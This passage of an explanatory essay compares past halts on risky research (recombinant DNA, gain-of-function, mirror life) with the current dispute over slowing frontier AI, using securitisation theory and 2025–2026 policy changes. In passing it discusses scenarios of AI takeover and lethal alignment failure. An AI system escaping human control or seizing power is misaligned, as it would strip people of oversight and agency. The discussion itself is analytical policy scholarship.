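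The eleven signers wrote that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", since hardly any data existed. They accepted that the halt might prevent some worthwhile experiments, and did not claim that the work threatened humanity's survival. They wanted to wait until scientists had either evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading, so nobody had to prove that the experiments were safe.

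Some scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The moratorium lasted seven months. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end it.

The participants knew little more about the danger than they had the previous summer. Philippe Kourilsky, one of the French participants, later asked how anyone could find out without experimenting and so taking at least some risk. To get around this problem, the British-based biologist Sydney Brenner pressed for using bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside a laboratory, so that it would matter less whether the new organisms were dangerous.

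The 1975 Asilomar conference agreed that the strength of containment should match the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment and a short list of experiments that nobody should do yet.

| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating or smoking |
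| Low | Most DNA from cold-blooded animals | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access |
| Moderate | DNA from mammals and birds | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in, weakened bacteria |
| High | Some genes that could make a germ more harmful | Air locks, showers on leaving, bacteria tested for inability to spread |
| Too great for now | Toxin genes, DNA from highly dangerous germs | Do not do the experiment |

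These grades were guesses, which Berg and colleagues called "difficult and intuitive" and expected to revise up or down. They had no probabilities to multiply by severities, so they ranked the experiments and began with stricter precautions than they thought they might eventually need. Ranking is easier than measuring because a biologist can judge that mammalian DNA is a likelier source of human disease than toad DNA without knowing how likely it is to carry a hidden virus. Unlike the other rows, the bottom row rules out some experiments regardless of what they might teach.

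Brenner proposed the wording that ended the halt, and attendees voted overwhelmingly for it: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Four or five people opposed the final statement as a whole, among them James Watson, who had signed the letter calling for the moratorium and now thought the new restrictions excessive. Science for the People, an activist group of scientists, wanted the halt to continue until the public had a say. The conference received the group's letter but did not formally discuss it, so the attendees, nearly all of them molecular biologists, made the decision without public input.

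NIH immediately adopted the conference's rules for federally funded laboratories and issued detailed guidelines in 1976. One category required strains of *E. coli* so weakened that only about one cell in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. A 1977 conference concluded that the standard laboratory strain was very unlikely to become a dangerous gut germ, and NIH began to loosen the rules at the end of 1978. In 1981 it exempted most work with that strain, which about 80% of studies used. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, lists these changes and notes that Congress considered bills ranging from requiring licences to imposing a total moratorium, but passed none.

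In his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served on the NIH committee that ran the guidelines, estimates that the caution caused a delay of two or three years at most. He thinks the worst mistake was that the 1976 guidelines had no clear procedure for revising them, so a proposal to relax a rule could look like an attempt to break it. Fredrickson complains that the strict rules hampered research into the risks they were meant to control.

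Fredrickson also warns against judging Asilomar by the fact that none of the feared accidents happened. That seems right, since the scientists of 1974 could not have known that none would. The lack of accidents is equally poor evidence that the containment worked, because the organisms may have been harmless all along.

### Making pathogens more dangerous

When the US government paused research on dangerous pathogens in 2014, it was already clear that the experiments could produce something harmful. In 2011, Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. Bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. In 2012, influenza researchers voluntarily paused such work for about a year.

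Laboratory accidents revived the dispute. In the summer of 2014, workers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. That October the White House suspended new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. People call this "gain-of-function" research, though the term also covers much harmless biology. The pause was to last until the government assessed the risks and benefits and adopted a policy. It stopped 21 projects, and NIH later exempted ten of them.

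The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby made the best-known estimate of the danger in 2014. Using the record of infections in American high-security laboratories, they concluded that each year of such work in one laboratory carried between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic, which they thought might kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. At 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory per year. Ten laboratories working for ten years would have about a 10% chance of causing a pandemic at the higher probability and about 1% at the lower.

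Fouchier replied that his laboratory was safer than average because his staff wore extra protection, had been vaccinated, and would go into quarantine after an accident. Given these precautions, he calculated that an escape leading to further spread would happen less than once in 33 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe.

The two estimates differ by a factor of more than a million. Lipsitch and Inglesby's is rough, and Fouchier fairly objected that records from other laboratories are a poor guide to one built for this purpose. But he got his own estimate by multiplying together the effects of several barriers as if they would fail independently, and one careless manager could weaken them all. Nobody can know a laboratory well enough to justify a figure like 33 billion years.

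The two sides also disagreed about the benefits. Supporters said the ferret experiments showed which mutations to look for in wild bird flu, so health officials could prepare vaccines earlier. Opponents answered that surveillance was too patchy to make much use of such a list, and that researchers could learn most of the same things by safer methods, such as studying viruses that cannot cause disease or testing single proteins. If they were right about the safer methods, the benefit to weigh against the risk of a pandemic was only the extra knowledge from the dangerous experiments.

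Both sides therefore framed the question as a trade-off, as did the policy that ended the pause. From December 2017, a panel in the US health department reviewed certain projects before the department decided whether to fund them. The panel asked whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method would work as well. In 2019 the journal *Science* reported that the panel had approved work in Kawaoka's and Fouchier's laboratories without announcing it. Critics objected that outsiders could not examine the panel's reasoning, which matters a good deal when experts' estimates differ by a factor of a million.

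The Covid-19 pandemic, and the unresolved argument about whether it began in a laboratory, made gain-of-function research a far more political subject. In May 2025, just before broader review rules were due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to replace them and to suspend federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research in the meantime.

In July 2026, a new federal policy on gain-of-function research replaced earlier rules that relied mainly on lists of named pathogens. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), the government will not fund research on any biological agent if the work has a substantial risk of certain outcomes, such as greater transmissibility or resistance to treatment, and could have significant negative consequences for society. Institutions that break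 the new rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

The title of *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, from CIDRAP, a research centre at the University of Minnesota, makes the ban sound more complete than it is. The prohibition applies to federal money, and research that only might count as dangerous can still get funding after a risk-benefit analysis and an independent review, according to Mondaq. Much therefore depends on whether an official classes an experiment as dangerous or only possibly dangerous, and words like "substantial" and "significant" leave plenty of room for disagreement.

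### Mirror life

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Living things use almost entirely one form of each. Their proteins consist of "left-handed" amino acids, and the sugars in their DNA are "right-handed". A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and scientists estimated in 2024 that the ability to make one was "at least a decade away" and would need large investments.

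In December 2024, 38 scientists published an article in *Science*, together with a 299-page technical report, arguing that nobody should make a mirror organism. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* says that several of them had previously had making one as a long-term research goal and changed their minds as they studied the danger. They resemble Berg in this respect, which makes them more credible than critics with nothing to lose.

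Immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the shapes of their molecules, as do the viruses and predators that keep bacteria in check in nature. All of these might fail to recognise the reversed molecules of a mirror bacterium. Such a bacterium could use fewer of the nutrients around it, but the scientists concluded that a sufficiently robust one might still find enough to live on. They could not exclude lethal infections across many species of plants and animals, including humans.

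The 2024 group therefore said that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. In the 1974 letter, Berg and his colleagues would have accepted a good method of containment as grounds for lifting their halt, but the 2024 group would not accept even engineered safeguards without evidence that the organism itself was safe. John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute, told HuffPost Greece's *Mirror Life* that absolute biological containment does not exist.

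A rough calculation supports him. A litre of well-fed *E. coli* contains about a trillion cells. If one in 100 million survived a spill, as the 1976 rules for weakened strains would allow, 10,000 would remain. That is tolerable with ordinary bacteria, because competitors and viruses eliminate most of the survivors. Mirror bacteria might not face those defences, and a single cell that could feed itself might be enough to establish a population.

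This is a fairly pure form of the survival framing. The scientists described a loss that nobody could reverse and put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to risk it, rather than estimating the probability of disaster and comparing it with the value of mirror bacteria. They did so before the technology existed, when no company or laboratory had a product or experiment to give up.

The case also fits Gardiner's conditions for choosing by the worst outcome unusually well. Nobody has reliable probabilities, the threat follows from known biology, and the benefits given up look small. Chemists can make individual mirror molecules without a living mirror cell, and the molecules are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. The scientists' proposals would not restrict most of this work.

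A living mirror bacterium could, however, manufacture large mirror proteins far more cheaply than chemists can, and so might a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins. A mirror ribosome would also remove one of the main obstacles to making a mirror organism. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China works on mirror-image molecules, has argued that the distant prospect of such an organism should not stop molecular research. The harder question is therefore how close to a mirror cell researchers may go. The 1974 signers never faced an equivalent question, because the experiments that were dangerous in their case were already easy to do.

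Lifting the halt requires compelling evidence of safety, but the most direct way to learn how a mirror bacterium behaves is to make one, which the halt forbids. Researchers can test how immune cells respond to separate mirror molecules, or how well ordinary bacteria grow on the few nutrients a mirror cell could use. Such tests might show that the danger is smaller than it seems, but they could hardly prove a whole organism harmless. In practice the condition may amount to a permanent ban, and its supporters might be content with that.

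Institutions have mostly sided with the scientists. *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report (kz24), relays a 2026 warning from the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers that self-replicating mirror cells could get past natural barriers, with potentially catastrophic results. It also reports that in July the American research organisation RAND proposed a strategy for preventing anyone in the world from creating mirror life, arguing that ordinary regulation might come too late once one viable organism existed. Researchers and regulators discussed the problem at a conference in Singapore in September.

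According to the same report, British government advisers pointed out that the reversed molecules that might hide a mirror bacterium from the immune system might also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells. That is a good reason to reject claims that mirror life would certainly end all other life, but a weaker reason to build a mirror bacterium, since the worst outcome would still be possible and the benefits would be small.

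In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, whose title quotes Glass, Ireland (2026) finds that preventing mirror life is harder than the apparent agreement against it suggests. Scientists can promise not to build it, and funders can refuse to pay for it. The Straits Times adds proposals for global rules and for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA. None of these measures yet binds a determined laboratory with its own money.

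### What made the halts possible

| | Recombinant DNA | Dangerous pathogens | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who called the halt | Eleven scientists in the field | The US government, as funder | 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to build it |
| What would end it | Better knowledge or better containment | A finished review and new rules | Compelling evidence of safety |
| Could the harm be undone? | Unknown | Pandemics end, but the dead stay dead | Probably not |
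| Who could do the work | Many molecular biology laboratories | Perhaps a few dozen specialised laboratories | Nobody yet |
| Benefits given up | Large, but only for two or three years | Disputed | Small, if mirror molecules stay legal |
| Enforcement | Professional pressure, then research grants | Federal funding | Voluntary so far |

The halt on mirror life is the easiest to justify by the size of the possible loss, and it also requires giving up the least. That is lucky, because the two facts are independent. If a mirror bacterium were the only source of a cure for cancer, the scientists' argument about irreversible harm would be just as strong, but far fewer people would act on it.

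Timing also matters. The British scholar David Collingridge argued in 1980 that people can easily control a technology early in its life but don't yet know what needs controlling, and that by the time they know, the technology has become expensive to change. The 2024 group acted as early as anyone could, so it had to argue from an organism that no one has ever observed. The 2014 pause came after the worrying experiments had been done and published.

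A halt should be easier to keep with fewer actors, though the recombinant DNA moratorium held among scientists in many countries. They knew one another, published everything, and expected to lose only a few months. In 2015, scientists at an international summit called it irresponsible to start a pregnancy with gene-edited embryos, but in 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from such embryos. He was imprisoned only afterwards. If a technology could cause ruin, one researcher who broke a halt would be enough to cause it.

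### Where money was not at stake

None of these halts stopped people from selling something that millions of customers wanted. According to Berg and colleagues, recombinant DNA had no practical application when the Asilomar scientists met.

*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes how a single experiment in the early 1970s alarmed scientists and encouraged entrepreneurs. Stanford applied for a patent on the DNA-joining technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, although both of its inventors had signed the letter calling for restraint. One of them, Herbert Boyer, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, a little over a year after the moratorium ended.

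From then on, the rules only got looser. By 1981, some of the Asilomar organisers were trying to replace the remaining mandatory rules with a voluntary code. Money may have influenced the loosening, but the evidence of safety that was accumulating in the same years would have justified it on its own. The history of recombinant DNA therefore cannot show whether a commercial industry would have accepted the opposite finding, that the work was more dangerous than anyone had thought.

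The means of enforcement would not carry over either. NIH could make university scientists follow its guidelines because it paid for most of their research. When the physician Martin Cline treated two patients with recombinant DNA in 1980 without permission, NIH restricted his grants. Companies followed the guidelines voluntarily, but there were few companies then, and the rules were becoming easier to meet. Even in medicine, industry soon outspent the federal government on research. Walters reports that between 1986 and 1995 American industry's spending on health research tripled to $18.6 billion a year, while federal spending doubled to $13.4 billion.

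Most frontier AI research is privately funded, so a government that wanted to stop it would need a law or an agreement among competitors. The moratorium of 1974 and the funding pause of 2014 involved neither. A scientist who stopped work in 1974 could expect rivals to stop too and risked, at worst, losing credit for being first, whereas a company that stops alone may lose its customers and the revenue that pays for its safety work.

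## What does calling a danger a threat to survival do in politics?

A government that wants to halt a profitable technology has to persuade people to accept its use of power, and few claims are as persuasive as saying that survival is at stake. Since the 1990s, international relations scholars have studied what happens when politicians make that claim, whether or not it is true.

### How an issue becomes an emergency

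In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde called this process securitisation. Other scholars call them the Copenhagen School, after the peace research institute where Buzan and Wæver worked. As Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains, the process works like this:

1. A speaker with some authority, such as a minister, declares that something with a legitimate claim to survive faces an urgent existential threat.
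2. An audience, which may be the public or only other powerful people, accepts the declaration.
3. Measures outside the normal rules of politics become legitimate.

Suppose a minister announces that foreign saboteurs are about to destroy the country's electricity grid. If parliament believes her, it may let the police hold suspects without charge, which it would not allow for ordinary vandalism. Otherwise, her announcement is only what securitization theory calls a "securitizing move", and the police have to follow the usual rules.

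In this theory, an "existential threat" need not endanger humanity, because the thing under threat can be a state, an industry, a national identity or a local species. The theory also applies whether or not the threat is real. Critical Legal Thinking points out that road accidents kill many more people each year than terrorists do, yet since 2001 governments have used terrorism, not traffic, to justify mass surveillance and war. Someone comparing expected harm would find this backwards, although terrorists, unlike bad drivers, may be trying to kill more people next time.

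In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver described a security problem as one that can "alter the premises for all other questions". A state must deal with it first, because if it fails, it will no longer exist to deal with anything else. This is the survival framing applied to states, and Wæver was wary of its consequences. By calling something a security problem, a government claims "a special right" to use whatever means will block it, and the governing elite decides when that right applies. He compared opposing such an elite to playing a game against someone who can change the rules at any time. The Copenhagen School therefore generally prefers to move issues back into ordinary politics, which it calls desecuritisation.

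People can agree that a threat to survival should come before other considerations without accepting securitisation. Securitisation concerns who may act on the threat and under what rules. For example, Britain's upper limit on the risk of death at work takes priority over almost any benefit, but ordinary inspectors enforce it under ordinary law.

### Long-term precaution instead of emergency

Olaf Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, argued that many dangers enter politics as risks rather than threats. A threat, in his terms, is a direct cause of harm, such as an invading army. A risk is a condition that makes harm possible, such as a country's dependence on a single supplier. Corry called presenting something as a risk in this sense "riskification". It leads governments to adopt lasting programmes that make the country less vulnerable, while securitisation, which presents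 something as a threat, leads them to try to eliminate it.

Judge and Maltby (2017), in *European Energy Union?*, used this distinction to compare how Poland and Britain saw the security of their gas supplies. Poland treated interruptions as a threat and Britain treated them as a risk, partly because they governed their energy systems differently. Judge and Maltby doubted that the European Commission could base a common policy on shared fear, because the two governments feared different things.

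| | Securitisation | Riskification |
|---|---|---|
| What the speaker describes | A direct threat to survival | Conditions that make harm possible |
| What the government does | Takes emergency measures to block the threat | Takes precautions and reduces vulnerability |
| How long it lasts | In principle, until the threat has gone | Indefinitely |

The last row shows a drawback of riskification. A programme to reduce vulnerability has no obvious end. Emergency powers can also outlast an emergency, but citizens can at least ask whether the emergency is over.

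Warnings about AI have so far led to a response closer to riskification than to securitization. In May 2023 leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Mentioning extinction looks like a securitizing move, but the signers asked only that the risk be made a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Governments responded by holding a summit at Bletchley Park and setting up institutes to test new models, without suspending normal law. Climate politics has followed a similar pattern, with talk of catastrophe but mostly piecemeal measures. Judge and Maltby note that Corry's distinction leaves open whether a risk can later "intensify" into a threat, as AI might after a serious accident.

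### Those who decide and those who are exposed

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann drew another distinction in *Risk: A Sociological Theory*, published in German in 1991. For Luhmann, a possible loss is a risk if people attribute it to a decision, and a danger if they attribute it to something outside their control. An engineer would call both risks. In Luhmann's example, getting wet was a danger before umbrellas existed, but now anyone who leaves an umbrella at home takes a risk.

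The same accident can be a risk for one person and a danger for another. If a town's councillors vote to build technology B, which has a small chance of destroying the town, they take a risk, while a child who lives there faces a danger. Luhmann thought that people accept probability calculations only up to the point where they would regard the loss as a catastrophe, and that those who make a decision place this point differently from those affected by it. If so, a developer who shows the residents a very low probability may not win them over, even if they understand it. The surveys on voluntary risk also support this view.

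The phrase "the risk of extinction from AI" does not mention anyone's decision to build AI, although some of the people who signed the statement containing it ran companies that were doing so. For them extinction was a risk in Luhmann's sense, a possible result of their own decisions. For almost everyone else it was a danger, a possible harm from outside. A company can answer that it faces a danger too, because its rivals would build the same systems anyway. This may be sincere and partly true, but every rival can give the same answer, and then nobody appears to have decided to build them.

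The distinction applies to caution as well. A regulator who delays a medicine takes a risk, and the patient who may die waiting faces the danger. Opponents of AI regulation make a similar point when they say large companies can afford rules that would ruin small ones.

### Vance's speech in Paris

At the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, J. D. Vance, the American vice-president, said he had come to talk not about "AI safety", the subject of the earlier summit, but about "AI opportunity" (Roll Call, *Remarks*, 2025). He said that people at such conferences were often too averse to risk. He warned that restricting AI now would unfairly help established companies, and promised a plan that would avoid "an overly precautionary regulatory regime". He also said that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" (Washington Times, 2025), but added that concerns about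 safety do not "go out the window" (RedState, *Lightning in a Bottle*, 2025).

This is the trade-off framing with the emphasis on forgone benefits, which are a serious consideration. But "hand-wringing" describes a mood, so using the word doesn't rebut someone who thinks the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 100.

Vance used the language of survival himself. Too much regulation, he said, "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He promised to "safeguard America's advantage" by ensuring the most powerful systems are built in the United States with American chips. In the Copenhagen School's terms, he presented the industry as the thing under threat and regulators as the source. The theory only partly fits, because he wanted fewer rules and did not ask for emergency powers.

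The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed Vance's speech as a "full-throated rejection" of precautionary regulation. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, thought other countries were also reconsidering the emphasis on safety, and cited Britain's newly renamed AI institute as an example.

### What the institutes kept and what they dropped

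Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after Vance's speech. In June the US Commerce Department turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| New name | AI Security Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Work it dropped or played down | Bias and freedom of speech | Risks to individual rights |
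| Work it gained | Criminal misuse of AI, with the Home Office | Tests of foreign rivals' models, and resistance to foreign regulation |
| Work it kept | Tests for help with weapons and cyberattacks, and research on loss of control | Tests for help with weapons and cyberattacks, and voluntary standards |

When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, the name changed more than the work did. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said at the time that the institute's work would not change, but the same announcement said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That change matters much more to someone refused a loan by a biased system than to someone who mainly fears biological weapons.

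*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) proposes using "safety" for protection against unintended harm and "security" for protection against deliberate attack. In its example, Alice sends Bob a message. A checksum, a number calculated from the message, will reveal accidental damage on the way. It won't stop an attacker, who can alter the message and calculate a new checksum to match, so Alice also needs a code that depends on a secret key.

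By these definitions, a model that escapes control because it learned the wrong goal is a safety problem. The British security institute still launched a fund of about £15 million for alignment research in July 2025. It seems to use "security" to mean national security, including protection from accidental dangers serious enough to concern the state. Lin and colleagues describe safety as "survival-centric", whereas the Copenhagen School connects survival with security, so two specialists could easily agree about a danger but disagree about whether to call it a safety or a security problem.

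The American changes went further. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that people had used censorship and regulations "under the guise of national security". The new centre was to guard against foreign rules that might burden American companies, which has little to do with testing. It also paid more attention to foreign models, and that autumn it published an unfavourable evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. But it stayed within the same standards agency and continued to test American companies' models under voluntary agreements.

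Neither institute could block a model's release, before or after its renaming. Work on the largest dangers mostly survived the retreat from "safety", while work on bias and rights lost its place. Critics of extinction warnings had long feared a result like this, although a change of government in Washington explains it at least as well as the warnings do.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out other concerns?

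Critics feared that dramatic warnings about the future would distract people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three online experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

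Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi had one group of participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about its immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated outcomes such as catastrophe and present harms.

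The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows how the headlines affected ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| How capable AI is of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not rated | +0.12 |
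| How likely they are in the next ten years (1 to 10) | not rated | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How large their impact would be (1 to 10) | not rated | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the +0.18 was clearly significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested, and it suggests that reading about extinction made people slightly more worried about present harms. The −0.42 is the best evidence of distraction, but it just missed the usual threshold for significance after the correction, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. People in every group of that experiment thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

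These results are good evidence against the claim that concern about one danger reduces concern about another, but weaker evidence about politics. A participant can rate two dangers 8 out of 10 without giving anything up, but a parliament has limited time and a research institute has a limited budget. The participants also saw only a few headlines in one sitting, while newspaper readers may see such stories for years.

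Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public involvement. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and see no place for themselves in the story. In their own message tests and other evidence, concern rose when the message was about lost jobs, damaged relationships or mental health. They work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, so they were looking for effective messages, and a message that fails to move people can still be true. Their findings and the ratings in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that the public has not fully accepted the securitizing move, though under the theory, acceptance by officials and company heads could be enough.

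### Objections to control

The strongest objection to calling a danger a threat to survival concerns power. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, argues that talk of existential danger makes political choices look like technical necessities. Wang's example is American policy towards China, where fear of what would happen if China "won" the race for advanced AI helps to justify limits on exports of computer chips. These limits raise tension between two nuclear powers, so they may increase the danger to humanity as much as reduce it, but few people weigh this once the policy counts as protection against extinction.

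Victor Zhenyi Wang also asks whose safety is at stake. He compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which covered discrimination, with SB 1047, a Californian bill aimed at preventing mass casualties and huge financial losses, and observes that a model could be safe under one and unsafe under the other. He quotes Kamala Harris, then vice-president, who asked about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, "is that not existential for her?" Her question is fair, since ruin can happen to one person as well as to a species. But after one woman is harmed, a legislature can still act to protect others, which would be impossible after human extinction.

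Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues in *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (2025) that many critics of AI safety misdescribe what bothers them. They call its supporters enemies of technology, or people who want to remove all risk from life. Toner replies that many supporters are early adopters who like bets with a small chance of a huge payoff. She finds a better explanation of what bothers the critics in *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998), by the American writer Virginia Postrel. Postrel divided people into those who favour dynamism, an open future that emerges from experiment and competition, and those who favour stasis, a future that someone plans and controls.

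On this reading, opponents object more to letting a few people make the decisions than to caution. Toner's main example is Bostrom's argument that if some future invention could destroy civilisation by default, preventing this might require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". She also criticises the assumption, common among AI safety advocates, that fewer leading AI projects would be better, and the 2023 campaign to make developers obtain a licence before training the most capable models. She objects that people who follow Bostrom's approach plan for the worst possible invention and neglect the harm their plan would do if no such invention exists. She suspects that most dangerous inventions are less extreme, and that their danger depends partly on how society uses them.

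This explains why someone can support strict tests for a chemical plant and still oppose a single authority over all AI research, which the contrast between safety and opportunity does not explain. By Postrel's standard, Vance's speech was mixed, since he defended start-ups and students against regulators but also wanted the government to secure one country's lead.

### When the threat is real

Toner expects AI safety advocates to answer that dynamism is no use to people who are dead or have lost all power to make decisions. She agrees, and suggests treating takeover by AI and permanent rule by a small group of people as threats to the same open future. She prefers measures that leave many people able to act, such as openness about models, protection for whistleblowers and outside audits. She would allow some delay before companies release the most capable models openly.

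The usual reply to securitisation theory is that a threat can exist before anyone speaks of it. A discussion of climate change in E-International Relations quotes Rita Floyd's definition of an objective existential threat as one that endangers survival "regardless of whether anyone has realized this". Some critics of the Copenhagen School think governments should securitise climate change, because only an emergency would release enough money and effort. Avoiding the word "extinction" for fear of what politicians might do with it could leave people unprepared for a real danger and would mislead them about why experts are worried.

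*Big bang, low bar* responds to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that criticised "fearmongering narratives about existential risks". When the possible loss is extinction, calling the danger hypothetical is not enough to dismiss it.

Evidence still has to settle whether the threat is real. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, examines each link in the argument for extinction, from an "intelligence explosion" to superintelligence to a lethal failure of alignment. He disputes *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He overstates the certainty of *AI 2027*, since one of its two endings leaves people in control. But he addresses the claim itself, which complaints about fearmongering do not. If each of the three links had a 1 in 2 chance of holding, given the ones before it, the whole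 chain would have a 1 in 8 chance. To bring the total below three in a million, the limit attributed to Compton, he would have to show, for example, that each link had a chance of less than about 1 in 70.

Calling a danger a threat to survival does not require giving anyone emergency powers. The halt on mirror bacteria, for example, has so far been voluntary, though the scientists who called for it thought they had at least a decade. People who expect dangerous AI within two or three years have less time for ordinary politics, and Wæver's warning about elites applies most strongly to their proposals, even if they are right about the danger.

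## How do the two framings divide the dispute over slowing AI?

Campaigners have been asking AI developers to slow down since at least March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. No leading laboratory did. In October 2025 the institute organised a much shorter *Statement on Superintelligence*, which asked for a ban on developing superintelligence. In July 2026 employees of AI companies published their own open letter.

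That autumn the heads of two leading companies joined in. On 12 September Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. On 30 November he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes five principles for legislation and lists steps Anthropic had already taken. The same day Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed limits on superintelligence in *People must remain in control of the future*.

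People in this dispute hold roughly four positions, and each uses "safe" differently.

| Position | What "safe" means | What developers should do for now |
|---|---|---|
| Stop until shown safe | Experts know with high confidence how to keep control | Not build the most dangerous systems |
| Pace | Safeguards keep up, and the remaining risk is very small | Build more slowly |
| Manage as an ordinary risk | Particular uses do little harm, and society can recover from failures | Build, under rules for each use |
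| Keep going | No hostile rival gets ahead | Build as fast as possible |

### Stopping until someone shows it is safe

Under the 2025 statement, the ban on superintelligence would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". This is a precautionary default for one kind of AI, and development of other kinds could continue. Lifting the ban would require public consent as well as evidence of safety, so a company could prove its system safe and still not be allowed to build it. Häggström found such consent missing from Bostrom's model of when to launch.

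The statement does not set a level of risk or name anyone to decide when scientists agree. Experts' estimates of the chance that AI causes extinction run from under 1% to about 50%, so a consensus is probably a long way off. Like the condition for lifting the halt on mirror bacteria, the statement's condition might amount to a permanent ban. Signers who hope to see superintelligence one day cannot tell from the statement when that condition has been met.

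Katja Grace, a researcher who founded AI Impacts, made the basic case for restraint before the first letter appeared. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) noted that people who feared a machine would seize control of the world often proposed first building another that would do so without destroying anything. She thought it at least worth considering not building such machines while it was unclear how dangerous they were. She also listed valuable technologies that societies had slowed or given up, such as nuclear power and human cloning. These cases show that restraint is possible, though few of the technologies offered one company or country as large an advantage as AI might.

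The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has a more detailed plan. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The pause would give people more time and show China that the United States was serious. The aim is to prevent anyone from building AI that could cause an existential catastrophe until people know "with high confidence" how to build it safely.

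Lifland would end the pause if China seemed determined to race. He would then have American developers resume as slowly as they could without losing, and would look for ways to slow China too.

Its weak point is time. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If both are right about the facts, the negotiators would have about a year before the Americans lost their lead. The first American and Soviet talks on limiting nuclear missiles took two and a half years, and missiles are easier to count than training runs. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei says, especially when judged by whether Chinese companies could push the frontier forward themselves and not just catch up. If he is right, the negotiators would have more time.

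### Pacing

Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice", where the chance of disaster is fixed and the only choice is whether to roll. People who build AI can change the odds through how they train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something seems wrong. He concedes that nobody can reduce the risks to zero, but says that with the right choices, "we can make them very small".

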